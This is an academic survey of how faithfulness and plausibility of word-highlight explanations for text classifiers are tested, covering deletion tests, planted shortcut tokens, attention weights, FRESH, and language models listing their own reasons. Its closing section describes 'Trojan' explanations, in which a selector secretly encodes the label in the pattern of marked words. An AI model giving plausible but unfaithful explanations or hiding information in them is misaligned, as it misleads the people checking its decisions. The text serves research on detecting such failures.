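Deleting "superb performance" leaves "Hanks gives a truly in a thin plot". A classifier trained on complete reviews has had no input like this in training, so its output may change because the text is strange, whether or not important evidence is missing. This is the main objection to deletion tests. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) credits its most concrete form to Hooker and colleagues (2019), who observed that one can't tell how much of a drop in performance comes from the missing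 information and how much from the unfamiliar input.

Hase and colleagues do not accept the objection in this form. They reply that, for a particular trained model, removing the words unambiguously caused the output to change. A model trained on incomplete texts might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

They think a better objection starts from readers' expectation that a highlight reflects what the model learned from its data about which words count as evidence. But the training data don't determine how a model responds to texts unlike those it was trained on, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as the random numbers it started from. In their example, a developer trains the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then tests it by replacing the word with a mask, a special token that stands for a missing word. Each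 importance score compares the model's output for the real word with its output for the mask. But the mask never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model had no chance to learn what to predict for it.

One response is to look for a less disruptive way of removing words. Hase and colleagues compared five ways on BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, by removing random words and measuring how much accuracy fell. The two least disruptive were replacing words with the mask and stopping the network's attention mechanism from reading them. On film-review sentences, deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 percentage points more than blocking attention did. The choice may matter less for comparing attribution methods. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) reports similar results whether one deletes the words or replaces them with padding, but both operations still produce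 strange texts.

A more thorough response is to train the model on such incomplete texts. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points.

The new training also changed the faithfulness scores considerably. The table shows both measures in percentage points for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by how the two sentences relate. The Anchors method looks for a small set of words that almost always produces the same prediction, and random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best.

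| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, model trained on incomplete texts | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, model trained on incomplete texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Anchors beats LIME on sufficiency for the ordinary models and loses to it for the others. The better method could really differ between these models. But Hase and colleagues suggest that the scores may have shifted because it is easier to find a set of words that pushes a model's confidence towards 0 or 1 when incomplete texts are unlike those it was trained on.

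Another worry is that random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons simply by trying sets of words against the test itself. A very good score may therefore reflect a thorough search for words that the model responds to, rather than show which words mattered most when the model read the whole text.

Hooker and colleagues proposed another test: delete the supposedly important words from the whole dataset and train a new model on what remains. If the new model does badly, the words were important. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that this takes a lot of computation, that the pattern of deletions can give away the correct label, and that it tests the new model instead of the one the developer wanted to know about.

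Like Hase and colleagues, they prefer to prepare the model for masked text in advance. They trained RoBERTa with half of each batch intact and the other half masked at random rates from 0% to 100%, and found no loss of ordinary accuracy across 16 datasets. They also ran a statistical test to check that masked texts were no longer unusual inputs for the model. Their results for ordinarily trained models support the objection to deletion tests. With every word masked, these models did worse than always guessing the most common label, so they evidently did not treat the masks as an absence of evidence.

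With the prepared model, Madsen and colleagues masked the most important words in steps, recalculated the attribution scores after each step, and compared the loss of performance with that from masking random words. On film-review sentences, leave-one-out, which masks one word at a time and records the effect, scored 51.6. Integrated gradients, which average the model's sensitivity along a path from an empty input to the real one, scored 31.8, and plain gradients scored 12.2. Multiplying gradients by the numbers that represent each word scored −3.7, slightly worse than chance. Leave-one-out has an advantage in this test because it also uses masking.

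Training on incomplete texts seems a good solution for anyone about to train a classifier. It doesn't help an auditor test an existing one, because retraining could change which words the classifier relies on.

### Planting a shortcut

Deletion tests also can't be checked on real texts, because nobody knows which words drove the prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by adding words to the training data that the model learns to rely on, so the right answer is known.

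In one example, four attribution methods applied to the same BERT model disagree about the word "eastwood" in a sentence from a film review. One gradient method gives it the highest score in the sentence, integrated gradients puts it in the middle, and LIME and gradient times input give it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the model relies on famous names couldn't tell from these highlights whether it does.

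Their protocol has five main steps:

1. Invent a rule that links new tokens to labels. In the simplest rule, "#0" means negative and "#1" means positive. Neither token occurs in the original data.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set the labels by the rule. Add these copies to the training set, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data alone.
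4. Test both on new texts that all contain the tokens. The mixed-data model should be right almost every time, and the ordinary model should do no better than chance.
5. Apply each attribution method to the mixed-data model and see whether the planted tokens come out on top.

Real shortcuts often involve several words, such as "3 out of 10" in a review, so Bastings and colleagues also tried two harder rules. In one, "#0" and "#1" counted only if a further token was present. In the other, the order of the two tokens decided the label. Three datasets and three rules gave nine test sets for each type of network. The mixed-data models scored at least 99.7% on all of them, and the ordinary models scored 50%. Results were very similar on texts in which the planted label contradicted the original one, so that the rest of the review pointed the wrong way. These results are strong evidence that the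 mixed-data models used the planted tokens.

The table gives precision on film-review sentences for BERT and the LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. Precision is the share of top-ranked words that were planted tokens.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
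| Gradient, by average | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

No method is best in every case. Gradient times input finds a single planted token every time in the LSTM but less than a third of the time in BERT. Results also depend on how a researcher reduces the gradient for a word, which is a long list of numbers, to a single score. Treating the list as a vector and taking its Euclidean length works almost perfectly for BERT, but averaging the numbers works badly. Bastings and colleagues note that some earlier researchers had used the average and rejected the length because it cannot show whether a word counts for or against a label.

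Madsen and colleagues object that results like these don't carry over to the model and data a developer cares about, because the results vary so much between models and tasks. Bastings and colleagues also trained only one model for each setting, used only English texts with two labels, and planted rules that never failed. Accidental shortcuts are probably weaker. Still, if a method can't find a token that decides the label every time, a developer has little reason to trust it to find an accidental one like "Hanks".

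Planted-shortcut tests and masking tests can also rank methods differently. On the same collection of film-review sentences, plain gradients clearly beat integrated gradients at finding planted tokens in BERT, but clearly lost to them in Madsen and colleagues' masking test. The models and settings also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but the sign of the scores probably explains much of the difference. Integrated gradients can separate words that count for a label from words that count against it, which helps when the aim is to make the model fail. When Madsen and colleagues ignored the sign, the score for integrated gradients fell from 31.8 to 13.7, close to the 12.2 for plain gradients.

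### The dispute over attention weights

Many of these tests grew out of a debate over whether attention weights can serve as highlights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reported that the weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this conclusion depended on the definition of explanation, and that a proper test has to take the whole model into account.

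If attention weights and gradients disagree in the correlation test, either could be wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this weakness, as Madsen and colleagues point out.

Attention had mixed results in deletion tests. In the ERASER results, its comprehensiveness was barely above that of random scores on the fact-checking dataset FEVER (0.037 against 0.034), but more than twice as high on film reviews (0.129 against 0.058). Gradients scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues cite Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who found it easy to train models whose attention weights mislead readers.

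All four of the original disputants then wrote a paper together, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020). They explain that by the time a modern network calculates these weights, its internal representation of each word already contains information from the words around it. A large weight on "performance" could therefore reflect "superb", or "Hanks", or some combination. They conclude that it is misleading to colour the original words by these weights and present the result as an explanation.

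The dispute ended in near agreement. Attention weights may be faithful for a given model and task, but researchers have to show that they are, as with any other attribution method. The joint paper also proposed a way to use the weights without settling whether they are faithful.

### Models that predict only from the highlight

A select-then-predict model avoids much of the difficulty because its predictor never sees the rest of the text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the neural version in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). As Jain and colleagues describe it, the model works as follows:

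1. A selector reads the full text and gives each word a probability of being kept.
2. The model draws a random choice for each word according to these probabilities, which produces a list $z$ of ones (keep) and zeros (drop).
3. A predictor reads only the kept words and outputs a label.
4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the expected error of the label, plus a penalty that keeps the selection short and unbroken.

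Jain and colleagues use this version of the penalty, where $L$ is the number of words in the text, $|z|$ the number kept and $d$ the share that the developer wants to keep:

$$\lambda_1 \max\left(0, \frac{|z|}{L} - d\right) + \lambda_2 \sum_t \frac{|z_t - z_{t-1}|}{L-1}$$

The first term is zero until the selection exceeds the desired share. The second counts how often the selection switches on or off. In the ten-word invented review, selecting "superb performance" takes two switches, so the sum is 2/9. Selecting "Hanks" and "superb" takes three, because the words are apart, so the sum is 3/9. The developer sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to weight the two terms.

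The model is hard to train. Ten words allow 1,024 selections, and a full film review allows far too many to try, so the model has to learn from a small random sample. The selector also learns only from how well the predictor does, with no direct supervision on which words to keep. When Jain and colleagues trained the model five times on short film-review sentences, changing only the random starting point, its F1 score for the labels ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

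Their alternative, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), trains the parts separately:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, the support model, on the full texts.
2. Score every word with any attribution method, such as attention weights or gradients.
3. Keep either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken passage with the highest total score, and throw away the rest of the text.
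4. Train a new classifier, the predictor, on these shortened texts alone.

The attribution method doesn't have to be faithful to the support model. Suppose attention weights pick out "superb performance" although the support model relied on "Hanks". The predictor receives only "superb performance", so the highlight still contains everything the predictor could have used.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Classifier with full text | Lei and colleagues' model | FRESH |
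|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Clinical-trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The table gives the label F1 score for the best version of each model. FRESH loses very little on full film reviews, which contain plenty of spare evidence, and more on single sentences, where 20% of the text is only three or four words.

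FRESH guarantees that the predictor used no words outside the highlight. Jain and colleagues state that it does not explain why the extractor chose those words or how the predictor combined them. The guarantee also doesn't prevent the extractor from passing on the label through its choice of words. FRESH can't explain an existing classifier, because its highlights show only what the new predictor used. A hospital or bank that can replace its model may find this acceptable if the loss of accuracy is small.

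### What people could do with FRESH's highlights

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people could use the words that FRESH selected. They showed people only the words extracted from 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions, in which the task is to decide whether a proposed answer is true. Three crowd workers guessed each label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and rated how easy the words were to read and understand from 1 to 5. Accuracy was calculated from the majority vote. This is also a test of sufficiency, with people in place of the predictor.

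| Source of the words | Films: accuracy | Films: confidence | Films: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: confidence | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 0.99 | 3.44 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Random, unbroken passage | 0.84 | 3.18 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered words | 0.65 | 2.09 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, unbroken passage | 0.88 | 3.39 | 4.17 | 0.57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
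| Lei and colleagues, scattered words | 0.84 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 0.66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| FRESH, unbroken passage | 0.92 | 3.31 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered words | 0.87 | 3.23 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |

People given FRESH's passages from film reviews correctly judged whether the critic liked the film 92% of the time. But they were also right 84% of the time with random passages of the same length, since almost any third of a film review reveals the critic's opinion. On MultiRC, people answered only four more questions per hundred correctly with FRESH's passages than with random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

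Readability depended mostly on whether the words formed an unbroken passage. Random passages from film reviews scored 3.80, almost the same as FRESH's 3.88 and the human rationales' 3.82. Confidence was not a good guide to accuracy. On MultiRC, people were slightly more confident with passages from Lei and colleagues' model than with FRESH's, but they got 57% right, compared with 69% when they saw FRESH's.

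## Whether plausible highlights are also faithful

Researchers have measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same texts and models to check whether plausible highlights are also faithful. If models relied on the same words that people give as reasons, most plausible highlights would be faithful, and there would be little danger in trusting them.

### Deletion tests on human rationales

A human rationale is about as plausible as a highlight can be, at least to people who think like the annotator. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran deletion tests on human rationales as if an attribution method had produced them. They used four datasets from ERASER (film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI), plus WikiAttack, which labels Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not, and SST, which contains short excerpts from film reviews. They trained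 four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, which was the most accurate.

Deleting the human rationale lowered the probability of RoBERTa's prediction by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset, so the marked words mattered a good deal. But they were often not enough on their own, since keeping only the rationale still lowered the probability by an average of 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC.

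Four of their examples show how a good human reason can fail these tests.

| Example | Fall without the rationale | Fall with the rationale alone |
|---|---|---|
| The marked evidence gives an album's release date but leaves out its title | 0.224 | 0.995 |
| A comment contains two personal attacks, and the annotators marked one | 0.001 | 0 |
| A man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying" down in the other, and the annotators marked those two words | 0.999 | 0.998 |
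| A harmless comment has nothing marked | 0 | 0.029 |

A person can fill in the album's title from the claim, but RoBERTa needed it in the evidence. Either of the two attacks in the comment was enough for the prediction, so deleting one changed almost nothing. A person needs only "sits" and "laying" to spot the contradiction, but Carton and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned how the two words relate. The model had also never been trained on two-word inputs, which may account for part of the fall.

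The harmless comment scores well on sufficiency only because RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even when it reads nothing. Carton and colleagues correct for such defaults by comparing each fall with the fall for an empty text. If $m(\varnothing)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction $j$ when the text is empty, then

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j}{m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}$$

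$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{m(x)_j - m(r)_j}{m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}$$

High values are now good on both measures. The harmless comment gets a normalised sufficiency of zero because its rationale is the empty text. The correction also matters when comparing models. Human rationales looked more sufficient for logistic regression or random forests than for RoBERTa in five of the six datasets, but deleting the rationales also had little effect on these simpler models. Their predictions may change little whenever the text is changed.

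A model's accuracy doesn't always fall with its confidence. In four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with human rationales than with full texts, either immediately or after training on rationales alone. Some of this gain may be artificial. In e-SNLI, for instance, the limits on which words annotators could mark reveal something about the label. Still, this suggests that people sometimes pick better evidence than the model does, in which case their rationale justifies the label well but doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its prediction.

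The type of task matters too. When Carton and colleagues removed random words from the rationales, those for film reviews and personal attacks stayed sufficient even after losing many words, because they contained several pieces of evidence that each pointed to the label. Rationales in e-SNLI and MultiRC became insufficient sooner, probably because their words are evidence only in combination.

### Training the classifier towards people's reasons

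A developer who wants highlights that are both plausible and faithful can try to change the model, so that it relies on the words people would mark. This is the approach of Resck and colleagues, who leave the attribution method alone. Their training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$w_1 L_{\text{label}} + w_2 L_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions. For a single text with human rationale $R$ and two random selections of its words, $N_1$ and $N_2$, the other loss is

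$$L_{\text{rationale}} = -\ln \frac{e^{g(R)}}{e^{g(R)} + e^{g(N_1)} + e^{g(N_2)}}$$

where $g$ is the model's score for the correct label before it becomes a probability. The loss is small when the human rationale scores much higher than the random words.

In the invented review of the Hanks film, the human rationale is "truly superb performance" and the random selections are "Hanks gives a" and "in a thin". The name model scores them at 0.5, 2.4 and −0.6, in that order, for a loss of 2.08. The praise model scores them at 2.9, 0 and −0.6, for a loss of 0.08. Both models have the same $L_{\text{label}}$ on this review, so only the new term is lower for the praise model. Training on this term would push the name model to rely less on "Hanks" and more on "superb", and a faithful highlight would change accordingly.

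Giving rationales more weight in training can reduce accuracy, because fitting the labels of full texts then gets less weight. To measure this trade-off, Resck and colleagues trained 30 versions of a classifier with different weights and looked for Pareto-optimal ones, meaning that no other version was at least as good on both losses and better on one. For the small language model DistilBERT on hate speech, agreement with human rationales rose with almost no loss of accuracy as the rationale weight $w_2$ increased, until both deteriorated near the extreme.

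They then picked one version for each combination of dataset and classifier and compared it with ordinary training. In the table, agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve for LIME highlights. Positive numbers are improvements in every column, including sufficiency.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy (points) | Agreement (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
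| HateXplain | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| HateXplain | Word frequencies | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Film reviews | Word frequencies | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
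| Tweets | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | Word frequencies | +0.24 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Agreement rose in all nine cases, though usually by very little. One reason the gains were small is that many highlights had no room to improve. The highlights on about half of DistilBERT's best-explained hate-speech posts already matched the marks perfectly. Excluding those posts, the gain was 3.3 points instead of 1.1. The researchers chose the versions by hand from test results, so the results in the table are probably somewhat inflated.

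The faithfulness results are harder to interpret. Sufficiency improved in seven cases, but comprehensiveness fell in six. Resck and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because comprehensiveness fell much less than sufficiency improved, although the two changes were nearly equal for word frequencies on HateXplain. The sufficiency gains are not very strong evidence of faithfulness, because the training rewards high scores for a human rationale on its own, and the sufficiency test also gives the model a few words on their own. A model could therefore do better on the test without LIME describing it any more accurately.

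Another way to use human rationales is to train a model's attention weights to match them, as HateXplain did. In a comparison by Resck and colleagues, that model had slightly lower agreement (72.0 against 73.0) but considerably higher comprehensiveness (0.53 against 0.40). A developer choosing between the two on plausibility alone would have picked the one that did worse on this test of faithfulness.

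### Users' ratings next to faithfulness scores

Overlap with marked words only approximates what readers think of an explanation. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) asked readers directly and also scored the explanations for faithfulness. They trained a simple classifier on 40,000 film reviews, and it correctly labelled 86% of another 10,000. They then explained it with four methods. LIME and Anchors explained single predictions, while the other two used simpler models fitted to imitate the classifier as a whole. Of these, a logistic regression supplied important words and a decision tree supplied rules.

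They recruited 42 people online to rate their satisfaction with each explanation from 1 to 5 and choose the one they trusted most. The table gives the 39 valid choices. The faithfulness scores are for a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Satisfaction | Most trusted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Same prediction as the classifier for 99% of reviews | 3.04 | 27 |
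| Decision tree | Same prediction as the classifier for 76% of reviews | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | Rules correct 65% of the time | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | Correlation of 0.92 between word scores and their effect on the output | 2.55 | 2 |

The explanation with the highest agreement was also the favourite, but people don't seem to have chosen it for its faithfulness. LIME also did well on its own test, yet almost nobody trusted it most. Cesarini and colleagues conclude from the participants' comments that trust depended on whether the words were relevant to the review's meaning. LIME often picked rarer words that felt unnatural. The faithfulness scores measure different things, so they can't rank all four explanations, and 39 choices is a small sample. Still, the participants are unlikely to have tracked faithfulness, since they couldn't see what the classifier did.

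### Asking a language model to mark its own reasons

A large language model that follows instructions can be asked to classify a text and then list the words that affected its answer. But the model generates this list the same way it generates any other text, so the list may contain words that people would usually consider good reasons for the answer instead of the words that affected it.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared such lists with the results of attribution methods. They measured plausibility by overlap with human rationales, and faithfulness by masking the selected words and counting how many predictions changed.

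Early results from Fayyaz and colleagues showed a problem with the faithfulness test. Without extra training, the open models were close to guessing on e-SNLI and FEVER and often gave the same label whatever the text contained. For Mistral and Llama-2, masking every word changed fewer than 2% of predictions, so no highlight could have scored well. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on each task. On MedicalBios, about 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations, the models already did well without fine-tuning.

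The table shows the two settings whose results are easiest to interpret. "Listed" means the model named the words, and "gradient" means the gradient-times-input method. In each case, the number of words was meant to match the number people had marked.

| Task and model | Overlap (F1), listed | Overlap (F1), gradient | Changed predictions, listed | Changed predictions, gradient | Changed predictions, random words | Changed predictions, human rationale |
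|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, fine-tuned Mistral | 0.35 | 0.43 | 16.3% | 41.3% | 27.0% | 50.0% |
| e-SNLI, fine-tuned Llama-2 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 33.0% | 46.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| e-SNLI, fine-tuned Llama-3 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 22.3% | 46.0% | 28.3% | 51.0% |
| MedicalBios, original Mistral | 0.44 | 0.40 | 19.3% | 28.4% | 5.5% | 44.0% |
| MedicalBios, original Llama-2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 20.6% | 37.4% | 15.9% | 50.5% |
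| MedicalBios, original Llama-3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 36.9% | 28.8% | 4.5% | 40.5% |

On e-SNLI, the gradient method was more plausible and more faithful than the listed words for all three models. On MedicalBios, the listed words were more plausible for all three models but less faithful for Mistral and Llama-2. A researcher who chose the method with the higher overlap would therefore have picked the more faithful one in four of these six cases, which is not much better than the three expected by chance.

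On e-SNLI, the words that Mistral and Llama-3 listed did worse than random words, even though they overlapped more with the words people marked. This result probably exaggerates how unfaithful the listed words were, because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask. Fine-tuning may also have made the models worse at following the instruction. Llama-3's overlap with people's marks on e-SNLI had been 0.43 before fine-tuning.

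In eight of the nine combinations of fine-tuned model and dataset, masking the human rationale changed at least as many predictions as masking the words chosen by the best attribution method. This is some of the better evidence that highlights can be both plausible and faithful, since a model that has learned a task well may depend on much the same words as people do. As the models improved at FEVER during fine-tuning, the gradient method's highlights moved closer to human rationales, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.97 between accuracy and overlap. The lists showed no consistent trend.

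A model can rely less on the words people highlight as it is trained further. Removing the human rationale changed 44% of Mistral's predictions before further training on MedicalBios and 14% afterward, although the rationales were just as plausible. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use other cues in the biographies.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reach the opposite conclusion about the lists. They tested four open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral) without fine-tuning. The models' agreement with people was mostly moderate on English film-review sentences, with a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 on news articles about forced labour and from 0.12 to 0.24 on claims about climate change. People also found the climate claims hard, and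 agreement among the three annotators averaged only 0.36.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers masked words step by step in the film sentences and news articles and recorded how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Early in the masking, this preference fell more steeply when they masked the words that the models had listed than when they masked those chosen by gradient times input or layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network to the input. The listed words were also at least as faithful as human rationales.

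However, the comparison with attribution methods was uneven. A list doesn't rank its words, so Brandl and Eberle searched for the masking order that lowered the model's preference fastest, while they masked the attribution methods' words in order of their scores. Masking the listed words in random order had a weaker effect. The search therefore shows that the lists contained influential words, but a reader who sees the whole list highlighted wouldn't know which ones they were. The comparison with human rationales is fairer because Brandl and Eberle used the same search for those.

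The attribution methods also assigned much of the importance to things outside the article, such as the marker for the start of the text. Language models need these markers for their internal processing, so this isn't simply a mistake, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which part of the article suggested forced labour. Within the articles, people's influential words included personal accounts such as "She told me", while the models' leaned towards facts and institutions such as "The Global Slavery Index", and the attribution methods' included "Reuters" and "CNN".

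The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because their methods differed. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned their models, included wrong predictions and tried to mask equal numbers of words. Brandl and Eberle used the original models, only correct predictions and a search. The results for Llama-3 on MedicalBios, where the list did better than the gradient method, are consistent with both studies.

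Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that masking can show whether a language model's explanation is faithful. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and small changes such as a missing comma can alter a prediction. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer. A model may also ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, so that it still predicts a sentiment after all the emotional words are removed. They acknowledge that this last case can be evidence against the explanation, because the prediction stays the same without the words that supposedly caused it. The other objections are reasons to repeat the runs and compare masking with harmless edits of the same size.

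*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests faithfulness without masking, by measuring whether a model's written explanation helps another model predict the first model's behaviour. Explanations raised the predictor's accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those from the best models corrected about a third of its errors. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations, but commercial models showed no clear trend with size. These results are encouraging, but an explanation can help predict behaviour without being complete, and the findings may not apply to lists of highlighted words.

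The older rankings are therefore a weak guide to the strongest models of 2026. The masking results above come from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the advantage of gradients over lists had already reversed between Llama-2 and Llama-3 on the same biographies. Fayyaz and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's lists overlapped most with human rationales, but they did not report masking results for that model. Outsiders also can't run gradient methods on a commercial model unless its owner gives them access to its internal numbers. The finding that overlap alone can't show whether a list is faithful is the most likely to last, because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

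### Whether plausibility should be a goal

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue plausibility at all. Jacovi and Goldberg start from the purposes of human explanations, which include learning, teaching, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame and persuading. A person who asks why a model made a prediction wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. A system designed to be convincing serves a different purpose from the user's, so Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

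*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also objects that an explanation's agreement with people gives no useful information about the model's mechanism. For example, an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image, can produce a plausible "explanation" without using the classifier.

Both objections are strong when developers adjust the explainer. In their paper on defining faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate component that learns from human explanations to write reasons for a model's decisions. This component can become more convincing while the model stays the same. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) shows why ratings can't detect this problem. Training a model's attention on human rationales produced explanations that human judges rated more highly, but they would have given the same ratings whether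 or not the model had come to rely on the highlighted words.

Resck and colleagues reply that they train the classifier, not the explainer. They also cite Zhou and colleagues (2022), who argue that if two explainers are equally correct, the one that agrees more with people may be preferable because it is easier to understand. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, found that most authors include plausibility among their criteria for interpretability. The review keeps plausibility as a criterion, partly because plausible explanations are easier to accept.

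Ease of understanding is a good reason to value plausibility. Getting users to accept a prediction is not, since they should sometimes reject what a model predicts. The case for plausible highlights is therefore strongest when the developer puts faithfulness first. If two methods describe the praise model equally well, and one marks "superb performance" while the other marks "superb" and a few scattered minor words, the developer may as well show the one that is easier to read. For the name model, she should show "Hanks", or retrain the model until it no longer relies on the name.

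Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions and take action. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so a developer who follows either approach still has to establish faithfulness first.

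## What readers take a highlight to mean

A faithful highlight can still mislead a reader about the model. If a select-then-predict model highlights "superb performance", its predictor received only those two words. Most readers will also assume, perhaps wrongly, that the model chose its label because the words are praise.

### The reasons a person would have had

Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on social attribution, draw on research into how people explain each other's behaviour. Such explanations combine causal attribution, which describes what led to what, with social attribution, which adds the beliefs or aims behind the behaviour, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People add aims very readily. In a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Someone who notices that a translation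 program always makes "doctor" masculine may likewise conclude that the program believes all doctors are men.

According to this argument, readers of a highlight think of why a person would mark a text. The person might be summarising, by marking everything needed for a later decision, or giving evidence, by marking words that support a decision already made, perhaps based on the whole text.

A select-then-predict model guarantees neither. Its selector may in effect determine the label before choosing the highlight, as in the "Iran" example, so the highlight may leave out what mattered. But the official prediction comes after the selection, so the highlight isn't evidence for an earlier decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two models that both give a positive label to a long, mixed review of a plastic book holder. One highlights only "nice", and the other something like a summary. A user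 who wants to know whether the holder's sturdiness affected the label learns nothing from "nice". The summary seems to answer her question, but it does so only if the selector was really summarising.

### A highlight that works as a code

In a more extreme case, which Jacovi and Goldberg call a Trojan explanation, the selector passes on the label as a code:

1. The selector reads the whole text and settles on a label.
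2. It marks words in a pattern that stands for that label.
3. The predictor recovers the label from the pattern and ignores what the words mean.

Suppose a selector marks two words for every review it classifies as positive and one for every review it classifies as negative. It classifies the invented review as positive because of "Hanks", then marks "superb performance". The predictor counts two words and outputs "positive". By the usual standard for these models, the highlight is faithful because the predictor received no other text, but any two words, such as "in a", would have produced the same label.

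The selector could also encode the label in the position of the marked words, or mark commas for one label and full stops for another. Jacovi and Goldberg expect such highlights to look implausible, which would at least make users suspicious. The two-word code is worse because the selector can still mark sensible words.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that marking a single feature is enough to encode the label when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels. In a ten-word review, marking the first word could mean "positive" and marking the second "negative". The proof also shows that this one-word code is the best solution if the usual penalty on long selections rises with every marked word.

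Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real models might do this by training a separate network to guess a model's prediction from the pattern of marked and unmarked positions, without the words. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent for the model by Lei and colleagues, which trains both parts together, and for FRESH, which trains them separately.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues' model | FRESH |
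|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Full film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
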